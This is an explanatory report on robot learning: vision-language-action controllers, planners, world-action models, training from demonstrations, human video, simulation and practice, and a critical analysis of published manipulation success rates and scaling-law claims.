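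The most striking test was folding shirts. Physical Intelligence had recorded folding mostly on a small, light two-armed robot, and never on a pair of UR5e arms, which are longer, much heavier industrial machines. π0.7 folded shirts with the UR5e arms in 80% of attempts. It also changed the grip. Operators of the small robot tend to tilt the gripper to pin the cloth to the table, but π0.7 gripped from straight above with the UR5e arms, which suits their size better.

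Ten of the company's most experienced operators tried the same job by remote control and succeeded 80.6% of the time. They had averaged 375 hours of practice on various robots but had never folded shirts with this one. (The paper gives three attempts each, and 80.6% isn't a possible score out of 30, so one of the figures must be slightly off. It also doesn't give the number of attempts by π0.7.) This resembles the trial for telling a bad controller from a bad body, and the controller did about as well as people using the same arms and grippers. But the operators had no warm-up and would probably improve with a day's practice. The task also tolerates some error, since a fold counts as aligned if it is within five inches (about 13 centimetres) of the right place, although full success also requires a neat final shape.

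The air fryer test shows a different limit, since the model could already make most of the movements but could not reliably put them in order. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) reports that when the robot was told only to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, it made a few false starts, did part of the job and never finished. It did much better when a person talked it through the steps, such as opening the air fryer and picking up the sweet potato. The developers had collected no recordings of this task. After a long search they found two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer, along with some related data from another laboratory.

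### A planner above the controller

A second model can supply the order of steps if that is missing. In this two-level design, a planner model uses the scene, the overall task and the steps so far to write the next step as a short instruction, which the VLA turns into movement. The planner can be large and slow because steps change every few seconds, while the controller has to run fast enough to guide the arm as it moves. General chat models can also act as planners.

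Physical Intelligence built its planner from the same kind of network as π0.7 and trained it on the coach's instructions. On five tasks that were new to the robot, including the air fryer task, the planner and VLA together did roughly as well as the VLA with a human coach. Teaching a task this way takes much less effort because nobody has to record new movements, but it only works if the robot can already make the movements the task requires.

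It also depends on the controller following the planner's instructions. A VLA whose training recordings always show dishes going into the dish bin may put them there even when told to put them elsewhere. Ai and colleagues tested this by telling their models to put the dishes in the rubbish and the rubbish in the dish bin. π0.7 did far better than its predecessors. The earlier models were also very poor at following a coach, so a planner would have been of little use to them.

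Even with a good controller, errors pass between the levels. If the planner mistakes a half-closed lid for a closed one, it moves on and the VLA carries out the wrong step. Verbal instructions also lose some detail, since a sentence can't fully describe a grasp. Subgoal images restore part of that detail.

### Predicting video together with actions

A rival design starts from a video generator instead of a vision-language model. Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, argue that still pictures and text can teach a network what a shoelace is but not how one comes undone, whereas video shows things moving. Their model, DreamZero, was built at NVIDIA and has 14 billion parameters. It predicts the next stretch of video and the matching robot commands together. In probabilities, this splits into two parts:

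*p*(video, actions | past) = *p*(video | past) × *p*(actions | past, video)

The first factor is the probability of a particular future video given what the robot has seen and its instruction. The second is the probability of particular commands given that video, which is a narrower problem of finding the movements that would produce it. Much of the difficulty shifts to the first factor, for which there is far more training data. Models of this kind are called world-action models.

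In NVIDIA's own tests, DreamZero made more than twice as much progress as the best VLAs on new tasks and in new surroundings. It also adapted to an unfamiliar robot with 30 minutes of recordings. However, the comparison came two months before π0.7, a VLA that does some of what Ye and colleagues thought VLAs could not do.

Generating video takes a lot of computation. DreamZero produces about seven chunks a second, but only after optimisations that made it 38 times faster, which implies that each chunk previously took more than five seconds. Much of the computation spent predicting video at run time may be unnecessary. *Motion Chain of Thought* (2026) reports that another group compared training on video with also predicting it at run time, and found that the training accounted for most of the gain. Some designs therefore use image prediction only in training. According to *Physical AI* (2026),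 GR-1 learns to predict images during training but only has to produce actions on the robot, whereas Seer needs the predicted images to choose its actions.

The two designs have also become more alike. π0.7's subgoal images are also predictions of the future, but the model generates one set every few seconds instead of continuous video. Ai and colleagues found that with these images, the network mostly has to infer which movements lead from the current image to the next, much like the second factor above.

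### Where these controllers fail

Learned controllers are still less reliable with unfamiliar objects and tasks. π0.7 often succeeds more than 90% of the time on tasks from its training, but 60% to 80% of the time on new tasks or new pairings of task and robot. The figures for new tasks and pairings are hard to interpret because, according to Ai and colleagues, the training dataset is so large that they can't always tell whether it contains something similar. Training on video may help with unfamiliar movements, but video doesn't show how heavy an object is or how tightly a lid fits.

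Contact that the cameras can't see is a harder problem. π0.7 receives images, text and joint angles, but no touch or force readings. If a pin wedges in a hole behind the gripper, the network may keep sending targets further into the hole, and the only sign of trouble is that the joint angles have stopped changing. A planner with the same cameras can't see the pin either, and a video model may well predict that the pin slides in. Ye and colleagues suggest that later models could predict touch and force as well as images.

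Small errors also accumulate. A grasp that is slightly off leaves the shirt in a position that few recordings show, which makes the next movement less reliable. If a job has 20 steps and each works 98% of the time, all 20 work only 67% of the time. Taking new pictures frequently and retrying failed steps both help, but some steps, such as striking a match, allow only one try. A video model's predictions can also drift from reality, since each builds on the last. DreamZero prevents this by replacing the predicted frames with real ones after every chunk.

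Finally, many of these models run on a computer away from the robot, so the network connection can be slow or fail. *World Action Models in Real Time* (2026) counts the camera, the network, the model and the sending of commands as parts of the total delay, which varies from moment to moment. Real-time chunking can compensate for some of this delay, and the developers trained π0.7 for delays of up to 240 milliseconds. But if the connection drops just as the robot sends a picture after 25 of its 50 commands, the robot has half a second of movement left before something on board has to take over. Stopping is fine for a robot folding a shirt, but not for one pouring molten metal or a humanoid in mid-stride. Running the model on the robot would solve this, but π0.7 with subgoal images uses at least five H100s, far more than a robot can easily carry.

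## How robots learn skills: demonstrations, human video, simulation and practice

A VLA built on a vision-language model can recognise a bracket before any robot training, but it has to learn to pick one up. Developers teach it using recordings of people operating robots, video of people working with their own hands, simulation, and practice on real robots. They usually combine several of these because each has gaps that another can fill.

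### Demonstrations by remote control

Imitation learning trains a controller to copy recordings of people operating robots. Each camera image in a recording comes with the exact command that the controller should produce. The recordings also contain only movements that the robot can make, since the operator performs the task through the robot.

Recording demonstrations is laborious. Each hour of recordings takes at least an hour of an operator's time, plus the time to reset the scene between attempts, and it ties up a robot. Ken Goldberg, a Berkeley roboticist who co-founded the parcel-sorting robot maker Ambi Robotics, compares the work to puppeteering in *Closing the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics* (2025). By November 2025, Physical Intelligence had tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, according to *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025). Recording 20,000 hours would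 take ten people a year of full-time work.

A robot that only copies its operators can at best match them, and people tend to work slowly by remote control. Good operators also rarely make the mistakes the robot makes, so their demonstrations give it little help with those. One remedy is for an operator to watch the robot work and take over when something goes wrong, which produces recordings that start from the robot's own mistakes. But Amin and colleagues note that taking over disrupts the robot's movement and that even experts vary in how well they do it. Corrections fix large mistakes but do little to make the robot faster.

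### Video of people working

Recording people doing manual work is much easier to scale up because it doesn't require a robot. In November 2026 NVIDIA released 100,000 hours of such recordings from Human-1M, its internal collection of a million hours. They pair video from the wearer's viewpoint with tracked head and hand positions and written descriptions (O'Shei, 2026, *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data*). Software can convert the path of the hand into a path for a robot's gripper, but the recordings lack data on joint torques, touch and the limits of any particular robot's motors.

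Figure, a Californian humanoid maker, has run the most informative test of whether such data helps. According to Fox (2026), in *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots*, its Index collection has more than 90,000 contributors a week and grows by about 35 minutes of human activity every second, or about 50,000 hours a day. In September 2026 Figure reported on Helix 2.5, a model it first trained on Index and then fine-tuned for three household tasks. It tested the model in 30 homes where it had collected no data, with toys, towels and bedding that were not in the training data for the tasks.

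For comparison, Figure trained a second network with the same design and task data but without Index. *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (박정환, 2026) gives the counts.

| Task | Requirement for success | Without Index | With Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding towels | All four folded and in the basket | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) |
| Tidying toys | All 13 to 15 in the basket | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) |
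| Making a bed | Pillows and duvet in place, duvet spread out | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) |
| Total | | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

(Figure's text gives the lower total as 9%, but its own counts come to 8.3%.)

Attempts earned no partial credit, each item had a time limit, and an attempt failed if a person had to step in for safety. Such strict scoring magnifies differences in performance. Suppose there are 14 toys and the robot has the same chance of success with each. A robot that handles 81% of toys correctly clears the whole room 5% of the time, and one that handles 94% correctly clears it 42% of the time. The jump from 5% to 40% could therefore come from cutting the error rate per toy from about 19% to 6%, which is a large improvement but less dramatic than the change in the room-clearing rate.

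The comparison network was also a weak baseline, because it started from random weights. Most VLAs start from a vision-language model, as Figure's previous model, Helix 02, did. The test shows that human data is far better than no pretraining, but not how much it adds to pretraining on the web. A looser comparison offers some evidence on that question. Helix 2.5 matched Helix 02's success rate with half as much task data, even though Helix 02 was tested in the places where its data was collected.

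The homes and objects were new, but the tasks were not, since Figure had fine-tuned a separate version of the model for each task. Others in the industry say the model doesn't really generalise, according to the headline of 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026). That criticism goes too far if it is about new homes, but Figure did not test the model on new tasks. The robot is also slow. It took more than five minutes to fold four towels in one video, according to ifeng's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026).

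Human video may work best alongside a lot of robot data. In December 2025 Physical Intelligence found that without robot pretraining, its network represented human and robot recordings quite separately. As the robot data became more diverse, the two representations overlapped more, and the network did better on tests of generalisation. Some skills may need less robot data. Figure's *Project Go-Big* describes training an earlier Helix model to walk through cluttered rooms using human video alone, but that task involves no grasping.

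### What the scaling laws measure

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to experiments, that predicts how a model's error falls as its training data, size or computation grows. A common form for data is

*L* = *aD*<sup>−*b*</sup>

where *L* is the error, *D* is the amount of data, and *a* and *b* are constants that come from the experiments. If *b* were 0.1, each doubling of the data would cut the error by about 7%, and halving the error would take about 1,000 times as much data. Language-model developers have used such formulas to decide how much to spend on training, because they can estimate the result in advance.

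Figure claims to have found the first scaling law for transfer from humans to humanoids. It trained four models of the same size on increasing amounts of data from Index, with the largest portion eight times the smallest, and fine-tuned them in the same way. The error fell smoothly each time the data doubled. Figure predicted the error of the model trained on the most data before training it, and missed by 0.54% of the total improvement over the eightfold range, according to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务*.

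But this curve measures action-prediction loss, not task success. The loss is the gap between the movements the network predicts and those in recordings that the developers kept out of training. Most moments in a recording are easy, such as moving an arm through air, while success often depends on a few moments of contact. The average error can therefore fall without the robot completing many more tasks. Figure's success rates come from a separate comparison of results with and without Index, and two points are too few to establish the shape of a curve.

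More data might stop helping a robot model unless the model grows too. Generalist AI's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* reports that robot models with around a billion parameters showed "ossification", meaning they stopped absorbing new data. In language models, researchers had seen this only at around ten million parameters.

A month before Figure, Dyna Robotics (2026) claimed the "first true scaling law in robotics" for DYNA-2, a world-action model pretrained on more than a million hours of first-person human video. The company equates this to about 170 years of waking life, which is correct for someone awake 16 hours a day. As with Figure's claim, a buyer would want to see that real robots complete more tasks as the training data grows. A falling prediction error would not be enough.

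### Simulation

A simulator calculates how a virtual robot and the objects around it move, using the laws of motion and a model of contact. The robot can fall over thousands of times without breaking anything, and developers can read the exact position of every object from the software. Developers usually combine simulation with reinforcement learning, in which a controller tries many movements and training favours those that earn a higher score, called the reward.

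Training in simulation works well for balance and walking. Figure trained the network that keeps its humanoid upright on over 1,000 hours of human motion data and in more than 200,000 parallel simulated environments. Even at real-time speed, that many environments would produce 23 years of experience in an hour. The network replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code, according to Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*.

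To prepare the controller for the real world, the developers randomised conditions in the simulator, such as the floor's friction and the robot's weight. Because these vary from one virtual robot to the next, the controller has to learn movements that work across the whole range of conditions. The real robot's conditions may then fall within that range.

Handling objects is harder to simulate. Goldberg points out that a grasp depends on changing contacts between edges and surfaces, slight bending of the material, and friction that varies with microscopic roughness. Nobody can measure all of these accurately, and an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. Randomising the simulation helps less here, because a movement gentle enough to work for every possible friction and position may be too imprecise to fit a connector.

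### Practice on the real robot

Practice on real hardware avoids this problem because the friction is real, but each attempt takes time. Amin and colleagues developed Recap, a method that gets useful training from a few hundred attempts. It starts with a VLA that has already learned a task from demonstrations, then works as follows.

1. **Collect attempts and corrections.** The robot tries the task over and over, and a person records whether each attempt succeeded. In some attempts an operator takes over to correct mistakes.
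2. **Train a value function.** This is a second, smaller network that takes the camera images and the instruction and estimates how far the robot is from success. Each time step counts as −1 and a failure adds a large penalty. Ignoring the risk of failure, a value of −1,000 means about 1,000 steps to go, or 20 seconds at 50 steps a second.
3. **Label actions by advantage.** The advantage shows whether an action brought success closer than the value function expected. The software marks the action as positive if its advantage is above a threshold for that task, and as negative otherwise. Operators' corrections always count as positive.
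4. **Condition the policy on the label.** The policy is the network that controls the robot, in this case the VLA. It trains on all the data, good and bad, with the words "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" added to its input. When the robot is working, the input always includes the positive label.

For a stretch of *N* steps, the advantage is

*A* = *V*(after) − *V*(before) − *N*

where *V* is the value. Suppose a robot folding a shirt has a value of −1,000, and 50 steps later it has −900. The advantage is −900 + 1,000 − 50 = +50, because the robot did 100 steps' worth of work in 50. If the cloth slips and the value drops to −1,100, the advantage is −150.

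The developers can then repeat the process with the improved VLA. In each round, they retrain the original pretrained model on all the data collected for the task so far, which keeps the model from drifting. Recap uses the same principle as the quality labels in π0.7, but a network assigns Recap's labels moment by moment, so the model can learn from a good grasp even in a slow attempt.

Amin and colleagues compared the resulting model, π*0.6, with the same model trained on demonstrations alone. Practice more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate on espresso making and on a varied laundry task, which they scored on button-up shirts. Final success rates were above 90% on every task except the varied laundry. The espresso robot ran for 13 hours.

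The model already succeeded most of the time on T-shirts and shorts, so the gain was mainly in speed. Throughput rose by 50% over two rounds, without any human corrections. Each round consisted of 300 attempts on four robots. Attempts were limited to 200 seconds, so a round took at most 17 hours of robot time, or about four hours per robot. Assembling cardboard boxes took more practice, with 600 unaided attempts and 360 with corrections in each round. Throughput fell after the first round but ended at twice its starting level.

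Practice can also correct a specific recurring error. The researchers laid out a shirt in a way that often led the model to fold it with the collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, the model folded the shirt correctly 97% of the time. The researchers also used data from the T-shirt and shorts task to train models with two standard reinforcement-learning methods. Both models had far fewer successes per hour than the one trained with Recap.

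Recap still needs people to judge the attempts, step in and reset the scene. The robot also tries only small variations on what it already does, plus whatever operators show it, so Recap is better at refining a method than at finding a new one. If every demonstration uses a clumsy grip, practice will probably make the robot faster but not change the grip.

### The 100,000-year data gap

Goldberg thinks that robots will eventually learn general skills from data but that collecting enough will take much longer than enthusiasts expect. He estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. The largest set of recordings of remotely controlled robots he knew of in August 2025 held about one year of data and had taken nearly a year to collect. At that rate, matching the text and image data would take about 100,000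 years.

He gives the conversion only in outline, but text alone leads to a similar figure. The biggest models train on tens of trillions of tokens, as Potter notes in *How to Train Your Robot* (2026). Take 15 trillion tokens, at three-quarters of a word each, and a person who reads 250 words a minute without ever stopping:

15 trillion × 0.75 ÷ 250 = 45 billion minutes ≈ 86,000 years.

The weakest part of the argument is its assumption that data is collected at a constant rate. If the amount of robot data doubled every year, one year's worth would grow to 100,000 years' worth in about 17 years. Collections have already grown a lot, though mostly in human video. The table gives their sizes in years of continuous recording, at 8,760 hours a year.

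| Data | Type | Years of recording |
|---|---|---|
| Largest remote-control set, August 2025 | Robot | about 1 |
| Ambi Robotics, over four years | Robot at work | 22 |
| Human-1M, public part | Human | 11 |
| Human-1M, whole collection | Human | 114 |
| DYNA-2 | Human | more than 114 |
| Index, at the rate of autumn 2026 | Human | about 2,100 added per year |

At that rate, Index would reach 100,000 years in under half a century. Goldberg would object that video contains no robot commands and that software can't recover finger movements from it precisely enough. Recordings with tracked hands capture those movements more precisely, and the Helix 2.5 result suggests that human data is useful even without robot commands. That result doesn't show that an hour of human video is as useful as an hour of robot data.

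Hours are also a poor unit for comparing robot data with text. Someone reading at 250 words a minute takes in five or six tokens a second, while a two-armed robot can record 700 command numbers a second, as well as images. Counting tokens and command numbers instead of hours shrinks the gap more than a hundredfold, although most commands add little information because they are so similar to the ones before them.

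Variety probably matters more than either count. If just 2% of the world's 5 million industrial robots recorded their work around the clock, they would produce 100,000 years of data in a year. Almost all of it would show the same welds and paths, which is one reason companies save so little such data.

Goldberg's solution is to put robots to work on jobs where the objects vary but the task doesn't, then use the recordings to improve them and extend them to similar jobs. Ambi's machines have sorted more than 100 million parcels this way. To make such robots reliable enough to sell, he recommends combining learned models with conventional engineering, such as explicit calculations of geometry and motion. He has a stake in this as a co-founder of Ambi, but the company has 22 years' worth of recordings, compared with one year in the largest remote-control dataset, which supports his point. The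 recordings don't yet show how widely the approach can be applied. Ambi used its sorting data to help robots learn to stack parcels, but that is a very different task from wiring a car.

### Adapting a model to a new job

A factory needs a robot that can learn its next job cheaply, even if it can't do everything, and this now takes quite little new data. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics On-Device 2, a VLA that runs on the robot itself, can adapt to an unfamiliar two-armed robot in a few hours, typically with fewer than 200 examples. If each example lasts a minute, 200 of them come to just over three hours of recordings. Parada doesn't give success rates for the adapted robots, so it's unclear how much more data they would need to get a job right.

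Teaching a robot a task usually takes several rounds of recording and training. In October 2026 Physical Intelligence opened a service that lets other companies upload recordings, fine-tune its models and run them over the internet. *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (Physical Intelligence, 2026) describes a pattern common to the company's early partners, whose problems ranged from inside-out garments to parts that landed in the wrong position. They collected demonstrations, trained a model, tested it on the robot, and used the failures to decide what to record next. For example, if a robot keeps dropping parts that land upside down, it needs more recordings of upside-down parts.

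Almond, a robot maker in San Francisco, spent four days on this loop before its two-armed robot could deburr spacers (remove their rough edges) that go into the robot itself. That is short for factory engineering, where designing the clamps and feeders for a new station can take far longer. But the result is a video of the job working, which doesn't show how often the robot fails. The loop also tends to slow down as the robot improves, because there are fewer failures to learn from. Finding ten failures takes about 100 test runs at a failure rate of 10%, but about 10,000 at 0.1%.

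## Measured dexterity: which manipulation tasks succeed and which fail

To measure a robot's failure rate, developers run the same task many times and count the failures, but few publish the counts. Google DeepMind has published more than most. In July 2026 it charted the success rates of Gemini Robotics 2, a vision-language-action (VLA) model that controlled several robots with the same trained parameters. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* lists the results by robot and end effector.

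| Task | Robot and end effector | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up from a shelf | Apollo 2 humanoid, Inspire hands | 76.3% |
| Pick up from a table | Apollo 2, Inspire hands | 68.4% |
| Pick up from the floor | Apollo 2, Inspire hands | 45.7% |
| General pick and place | Two Franka arms, Robotiq gripper | 74.2% |
| Kitting with varied tools | Two Franka arms, Robotiq gripper | 78.9% |
| Precise insertion | Two Franka arms, Robotiq gripper | 89.6% |
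| Unscrew a light bulb | Apollo 2, SharpaWave hands | 92% |
| Screw in a light bulb | Apollo 2, SharpaWave hands | 36% |
| Tie a rubbish bag | Apollo 2, SharpaWave hands | 44% |
| Ziplock bag | Apollo 2, SharpaWave hands | 40% |
| Dustpan | Apollo 2, SharpaWave hands | 32% |

These figures come without trial counts or definitions of success. But the five rates for the SharpaWave hands are all multiples of 4%, as they would be if each task had been attempted 25 times.

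### What 25 attempts can tell

Suppose a robot succeeds in 18 of 20 attempts. Its measured rate is 90%, but with so few attempts luck matters a lot. A 95% interval expresses this uncertainty as a range. If many laboratories repeated the experiment and each worked out its own range, about 95% of the ranges would contain the robot's true long-run rate. A common version is the Wilson interval:

( *p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ) ÷ ( 1 + *z*²/*n* )

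Here *p* is the measured success rate, *n* is the number of attempts, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 18 successes in 20 attempts, the interval is 70% to 97%. A robot at the bottom of that range fails about ten times as often as one at the top. For 180 successes in 200, the interval is 85% to 93%.

If DeepMind made 25 attempts at each task, the interval for unscrewing a bulb is 75% to 98%, and for screwing one in it is 20% to 55%. These intervals don't overlap, so the difference is probably not luck. Luck could easily explain the order of the other three tasks, though, because the intervals for tying a bag (27% to 63%) and the dustpan task (17% to 52%) overlap with each other and with the one for screwing in a bulb.

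An interval like this accounts only for chance variation between trials, not for a different table, a worn robot finger, or a developer who reports only the tasks that went well.

### Picking, placing and inserting

Apollo 2 did much worse at floor level than at shelf height. Much of the difference probably comes from the difficulty of balancing. To reach the floor, a humanoid has to crouch and keep its balance while stretching out an arm, and any sway in the legs also moves the hand.

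With grippers, precise insertion succeeded more often than general pick and place, even though a robot usually has to pick a part up before inserting it. This is likely because a general test varies the objects and instructions, so the robot can fail by choosing a bad grasp or the wrong object, while an insertion test can use a few parts that the training covered well. Insertion also gets harder as the fit gets tighter. A peg with a millimetre of clearance is far easier to insert than a bearing with a few hundredths, and a factory can't tell from the 89.6% insertion success rate which of these the robot could manage.

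Utomo (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2*, notes that the grippers beat the five-fingered hands almost everywhere, and concludes that the extra degrees of freedom made fine work worse. In a caption Utomo quotes, DeepMind concedes that "multi-finger dexterous manipulation remains challenging". But the hands and the grippers were not tested on any of the same tasks. Sealing a bag is harder than putting a peg in a hole with either, so a fair comparison would need both to do the same task.

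### Why unscrewing a bulb is easier than screwing one in

Google DeepMind's product page *Gemini Robotics 2* gives screwing in a light bulb as an example of the robot's finesse, but the robot failed in almost two-thirds of its attempts. It used the same hands and controller to unscrew bulbs. The two tasks may have had different amounts of training data, but the physics alone would make screwing in a bulb much harder than unscrewing one.

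The socket's thread holds an installed bulb upright and on the right axis, so the fingers only have to grip it and turn. If they slip, the bulb stays in place and the robot can try again. Once the bulb has come loose, it turns easily.

Screwing a bulb in requires more:

1. The robot has to bring the base to the socket, while its own fingers and the bulb hide the opening from the cameras.
2. It has to line up the two threads. If the bulb tilts by a few degrees, the threads can cross and jam.
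3. It has to push lightly while turning, then let go to take a new grip. If it lets go before the thread has caught, the bulb tips over or falls.
4. It has to stop at the right moment. A loose bulb may not light, and too much force can break the glass.

Once the thread has caught, turning the bulb allows about the same margin for error in either direction. If the robot managed that part 92% of the time, as it did when unscrewing, the other steps together must have worked only about 39% of the time to give an overall success rate of roughly 36% (0.92 × 0.39 ≈ 0.36).

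The last step is also hard to judge by eye. The thread on a common household bulb advances less than four millimetres per turn, so a bulb half a turn short of tight looks almost finished. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* uses tightening a bulb as an example of a job that the planner should check before the robot moves on. In one test, ER 2, the planner model that DeepMind released alongside the VLA, had to estimate from a video frame how much of a task was complete, choosing between five ranges from 0–20% to 80–100%. It was right 57.4% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. It did better at the simpler task of judging whether a task had succeeded, with 82.4% accuracy on video, according to Utomo.

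### Tools, cloth and bags

DeepMind released its next VLA in November 2026, and *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) calls it the company's most capable yet. DeepMind tested it in the laboratory on more than 200 real tasks, including serving food with tongs, tying bows on gift boxes and pipetting liquids. *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reports that success rates rose by 30% to 100% over an earlier baseline, depending on the type of task, and that the robots worked 20% to 30% faster.

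The gains in success rate are relative, so a 30% gain raises a 50% rate to 65%, not 80%. A 100% gain could mean going from 40% to 80% or from 5% to 10%. The absolute rates are therefore more useful, and 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) gives them for seven tasks.

| Task | Baseline | Gemini Robotics 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Serve pastries with tongs | 5% | 100% |
| Close the lid of a toolbox | 0% | 93% |
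| Take down a hanging cup and put it on a table | 29% | 75% |
| Untie a ribbon bow | 0% | 70% |
| Hang up a cardigan | 0% | 62% |
| Sweep rubbish into a dustpan with a brush | 0% | 52% |
| Fold trousers | 0% | 40% |

These seven tasks are not typical of the 200. The success rate rose by a relative 159% on the cup task and 1,900% on the tongs task, and no relative gain can be calculated for a task that started at zero. The overall range of 30% to 100% must therefore describe averages for groups of tasks, and DeepMind seems to have charted some of its biggest improvements. 智东西 doesn't give the number of attempts or identify the robot used for each task, though the model runs on both Apollo 2 with SharpaWave hands and Franka arms with grippers.

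Gemini Robotics 2 scored 32% with a dustpan in July, but the November baseline scored zero. The baseline may have been a different model, or the set-up may have changed, so it is risky to combine the two sets of figures. The improvement from July to November could be 20 percentage points or some other amount.

DeepMind also reports that a method for steering around hazards raised the rate of safe completion by 33% near obstacles and 43% near people. Without the starting rates, it is hard to tell how often the robot works safely. A 43% gain could raise the rate from 14% to 20% or from 63% to 90%.

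These tasks show the same physical pattern as the light bulbs. A toolbox lid's hinge guides it shut, so the robot can close it even with a somewhat crooked push. Tongs are a simple tool, and a pastry doesn't have to land in an exact place. When the robot folds trousers, nothing guides the fabric, and a poor first fold spoils the second.

Other results with clothes are much higher than 40%. Physical Intelligence's π0.7 folded shirts with unfamiliar robot arms in 80% of attempts, and the company's practice method raised success with T-shirts and shorts above 90%. The garments and scoring differed, but these results suggest that a robot can learn to handle simple clothes if it trains on them enough.

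Robots still struggle with bags because thin plastic clings to itself, and to open or tie a bag the robot has to separate two layers that a camera can hardly tell apart. In September 2024, Google DeepMind (2024) showed a two-armed robot tying a shoelace with grippers. Almost two years later, a newer model tied a rubbish bag in fewer than half of its attempts. The tasks differ, but they illustrate how long it can take to turn a first demonstration into a dependable skill.

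None of the eleven results in July or the seven in November involves a cable. The closest task is untying a ribbon, which is easier than wiring a machine because the ribbon only has to come loose. To wire a machine, a robot has to run a flexible cable along a set route and then insert it precisely into a connector. Physical Intelligence's robots have plugged in a network cable, which tests the insertion.

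### The Robot Olympics

A developer that chooses its own tasks can pick ones that suit its robot. In December 2025, Physical Intelligence instead took on the "Robot Olympics", a list of everyday chores proposed by Benjie Holson, the critic of today's remote-control equipment. The list has five events, each with a bronze, a silver and a gold task.

For *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), Physical Intelligence fine-tuned a model based on π0.6 for each task, usually with less than nine hours of new data. This table shows the hardest task the robots completed within the rules.

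| Event | Hardest task completed | Medal |
|---|---|---|
| Full body | Go through a self-closing door with a lever handle | Gold |
| Laundry | Turn a sock inside out | Silver |
| Basic tool use | Use a key | Gold |
| Fingertips | Pick up mock dog mess with a bag | Silver |
| Slippery when wet | Clean a greasy pan | Gold |

The robot missed the other two golds because of its hardware. One required turning a dress shirt the right way out and hanging it up, but the gripper was too wide for the sleeve. The other required peeling an orange. The robot did this with a metal tool, which broke the rules, so the company didn't count it.

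The key task is the clearest test here of turning an object while holding it. The robot picked the key up from a table and had to reorient it with its grippers without putting it down.

A medal only shows that the robot did the task. On average, the models succeeded 52% of the time and completed 72% of the steps (the "task progress" score), so many failed attempts got through much of the task. The company hadn't tried to make the models as reliable as possible. It gives no success rate or number of attempts for individual tasks, so success rates could vary as widely across them as they did between DeepMind's two bulb tasks.

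For comparison, Physical Intelligence fine-tuned an ordinary vision-language model on the same tasks, and it never succeeded, averaging 9% progress. A few hours of examples were therefore enough for the successful model only because it had already learned from a lot of other robot data.

In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, Holson said he used to think home robots were at least 15 years away and now thinks they are at least six years away. He called the results "incredibly impressive" but sees reliability and safety as the biggest bottleneck. He raised the case of a robot facing a different table under different lighting.

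### When the conditions change

Some older DeepMind figures are relevant to Holson's point. In 2025 the company tested its Gemini Robotics 1.5 model using a progress score, where 1 means a finished task. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* reports a score of 0.83 under familiar conditions. The score was 0.81 when the scene looked different, 0.76 when the instructions were worded differently, 0.70 when the task was new, and 0.54 when the robot needed new movements.

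So a change of appearance lowered scores much less than a movement the robot hadn't learned. This suggests that a factory would have less trouble moving a trained robot to another bench than giving it a new job. But the scores are averages of partial credit, so a robot can lose very little progress and still fail more often if the change spoils the final step.

A new robot body is a bigger change. In July 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) reported results for its smaller On-Device 2 model on robots that appeared only in the last stage of its training. Success rose with the hours of data for each task, from 6.7% to 53.3% on the SO101, a small, cheap arm, and from 24.4% to 75.6% on a robot from Dexmate. (All four rates match whole numbers of successes out of 45, so each may be based on 45 attempts.) The few hours of adaptation that DeepMind advertises are enough to get a new robot working, but the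 better of the two still failed about one time in four.

### Tests by other people

A developer also decides how to lay out the table and when to call an attempt a success. In several projects, someone other than the developer makes those decisions. In RoboArena, evaluators at different universities choose their own tasks and compare two models without knowing which is which. This produces a fair ranking but not a success rate that a factory could use for planning. RoboChallenge runs outside developers' models on its own robots, using a fixed set of tabletop tasks.

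BEHAVIOR tests models on long household chores in a simulator. Every model can work in exactly the same kitchen, but the results depend on how accurately the simulator reproduces physical contact. The assembly task boards from NIST, the US standards agency, are the closest of these benchmarks to factory work. They hold standard parts such as pegs, screws, gears, connectors, belts and cables, and any laboratory can build the same board.

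NIST is also involved in humanoid challenges at a robotics conference in Santa Clara from 6 to 9 December 2026, according to *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain* (robotsandstartups).

Developers often test their rivals' models, which provides another check on performance. Wizwand's *Robot Manipulation on Real-world robot experiments* lists results from November 2025 for a model called E0 and for Physical Intelligence's π0 on eight real-robot tasks. π0 succeeded 43.1% of the time on average. Its success rate was 60% for picking something up but only 10% for putting something away and then closing the container. The rates for individual tasks are all multiples of 5%, which suggests 20 attempts per task.

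The table lists E0's average as 45.6%, but its eight individual rates average 48.1%. Even the higher figure puts E0 only five points ahead. With 160 attempts per model, chance alone could easily produce a ten-point gap, so the test doesn't show which model is better.

The gap between π0's 43% and the much higher rates that Physical Intelligence reports for its newer models doesn't show that developers exaggerate. π0 was already a year old, the tasks were different, and a rival has little reason to spend weeks fine-tuning somebody else's model. A fair check would have an outsider repeat a developer's own test with the same model and objects.

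Simulated scores can mislead in the other direction. Utomo quotes a commenter who works on robot models as saying that nearly every model now gets about 95% on LIBERO, a popular simulated benchmark. A test that nearly every model passes can no longer separate good models from better ones, and a high score on it is weak evidence of how well a model handles real bags and bulbs.

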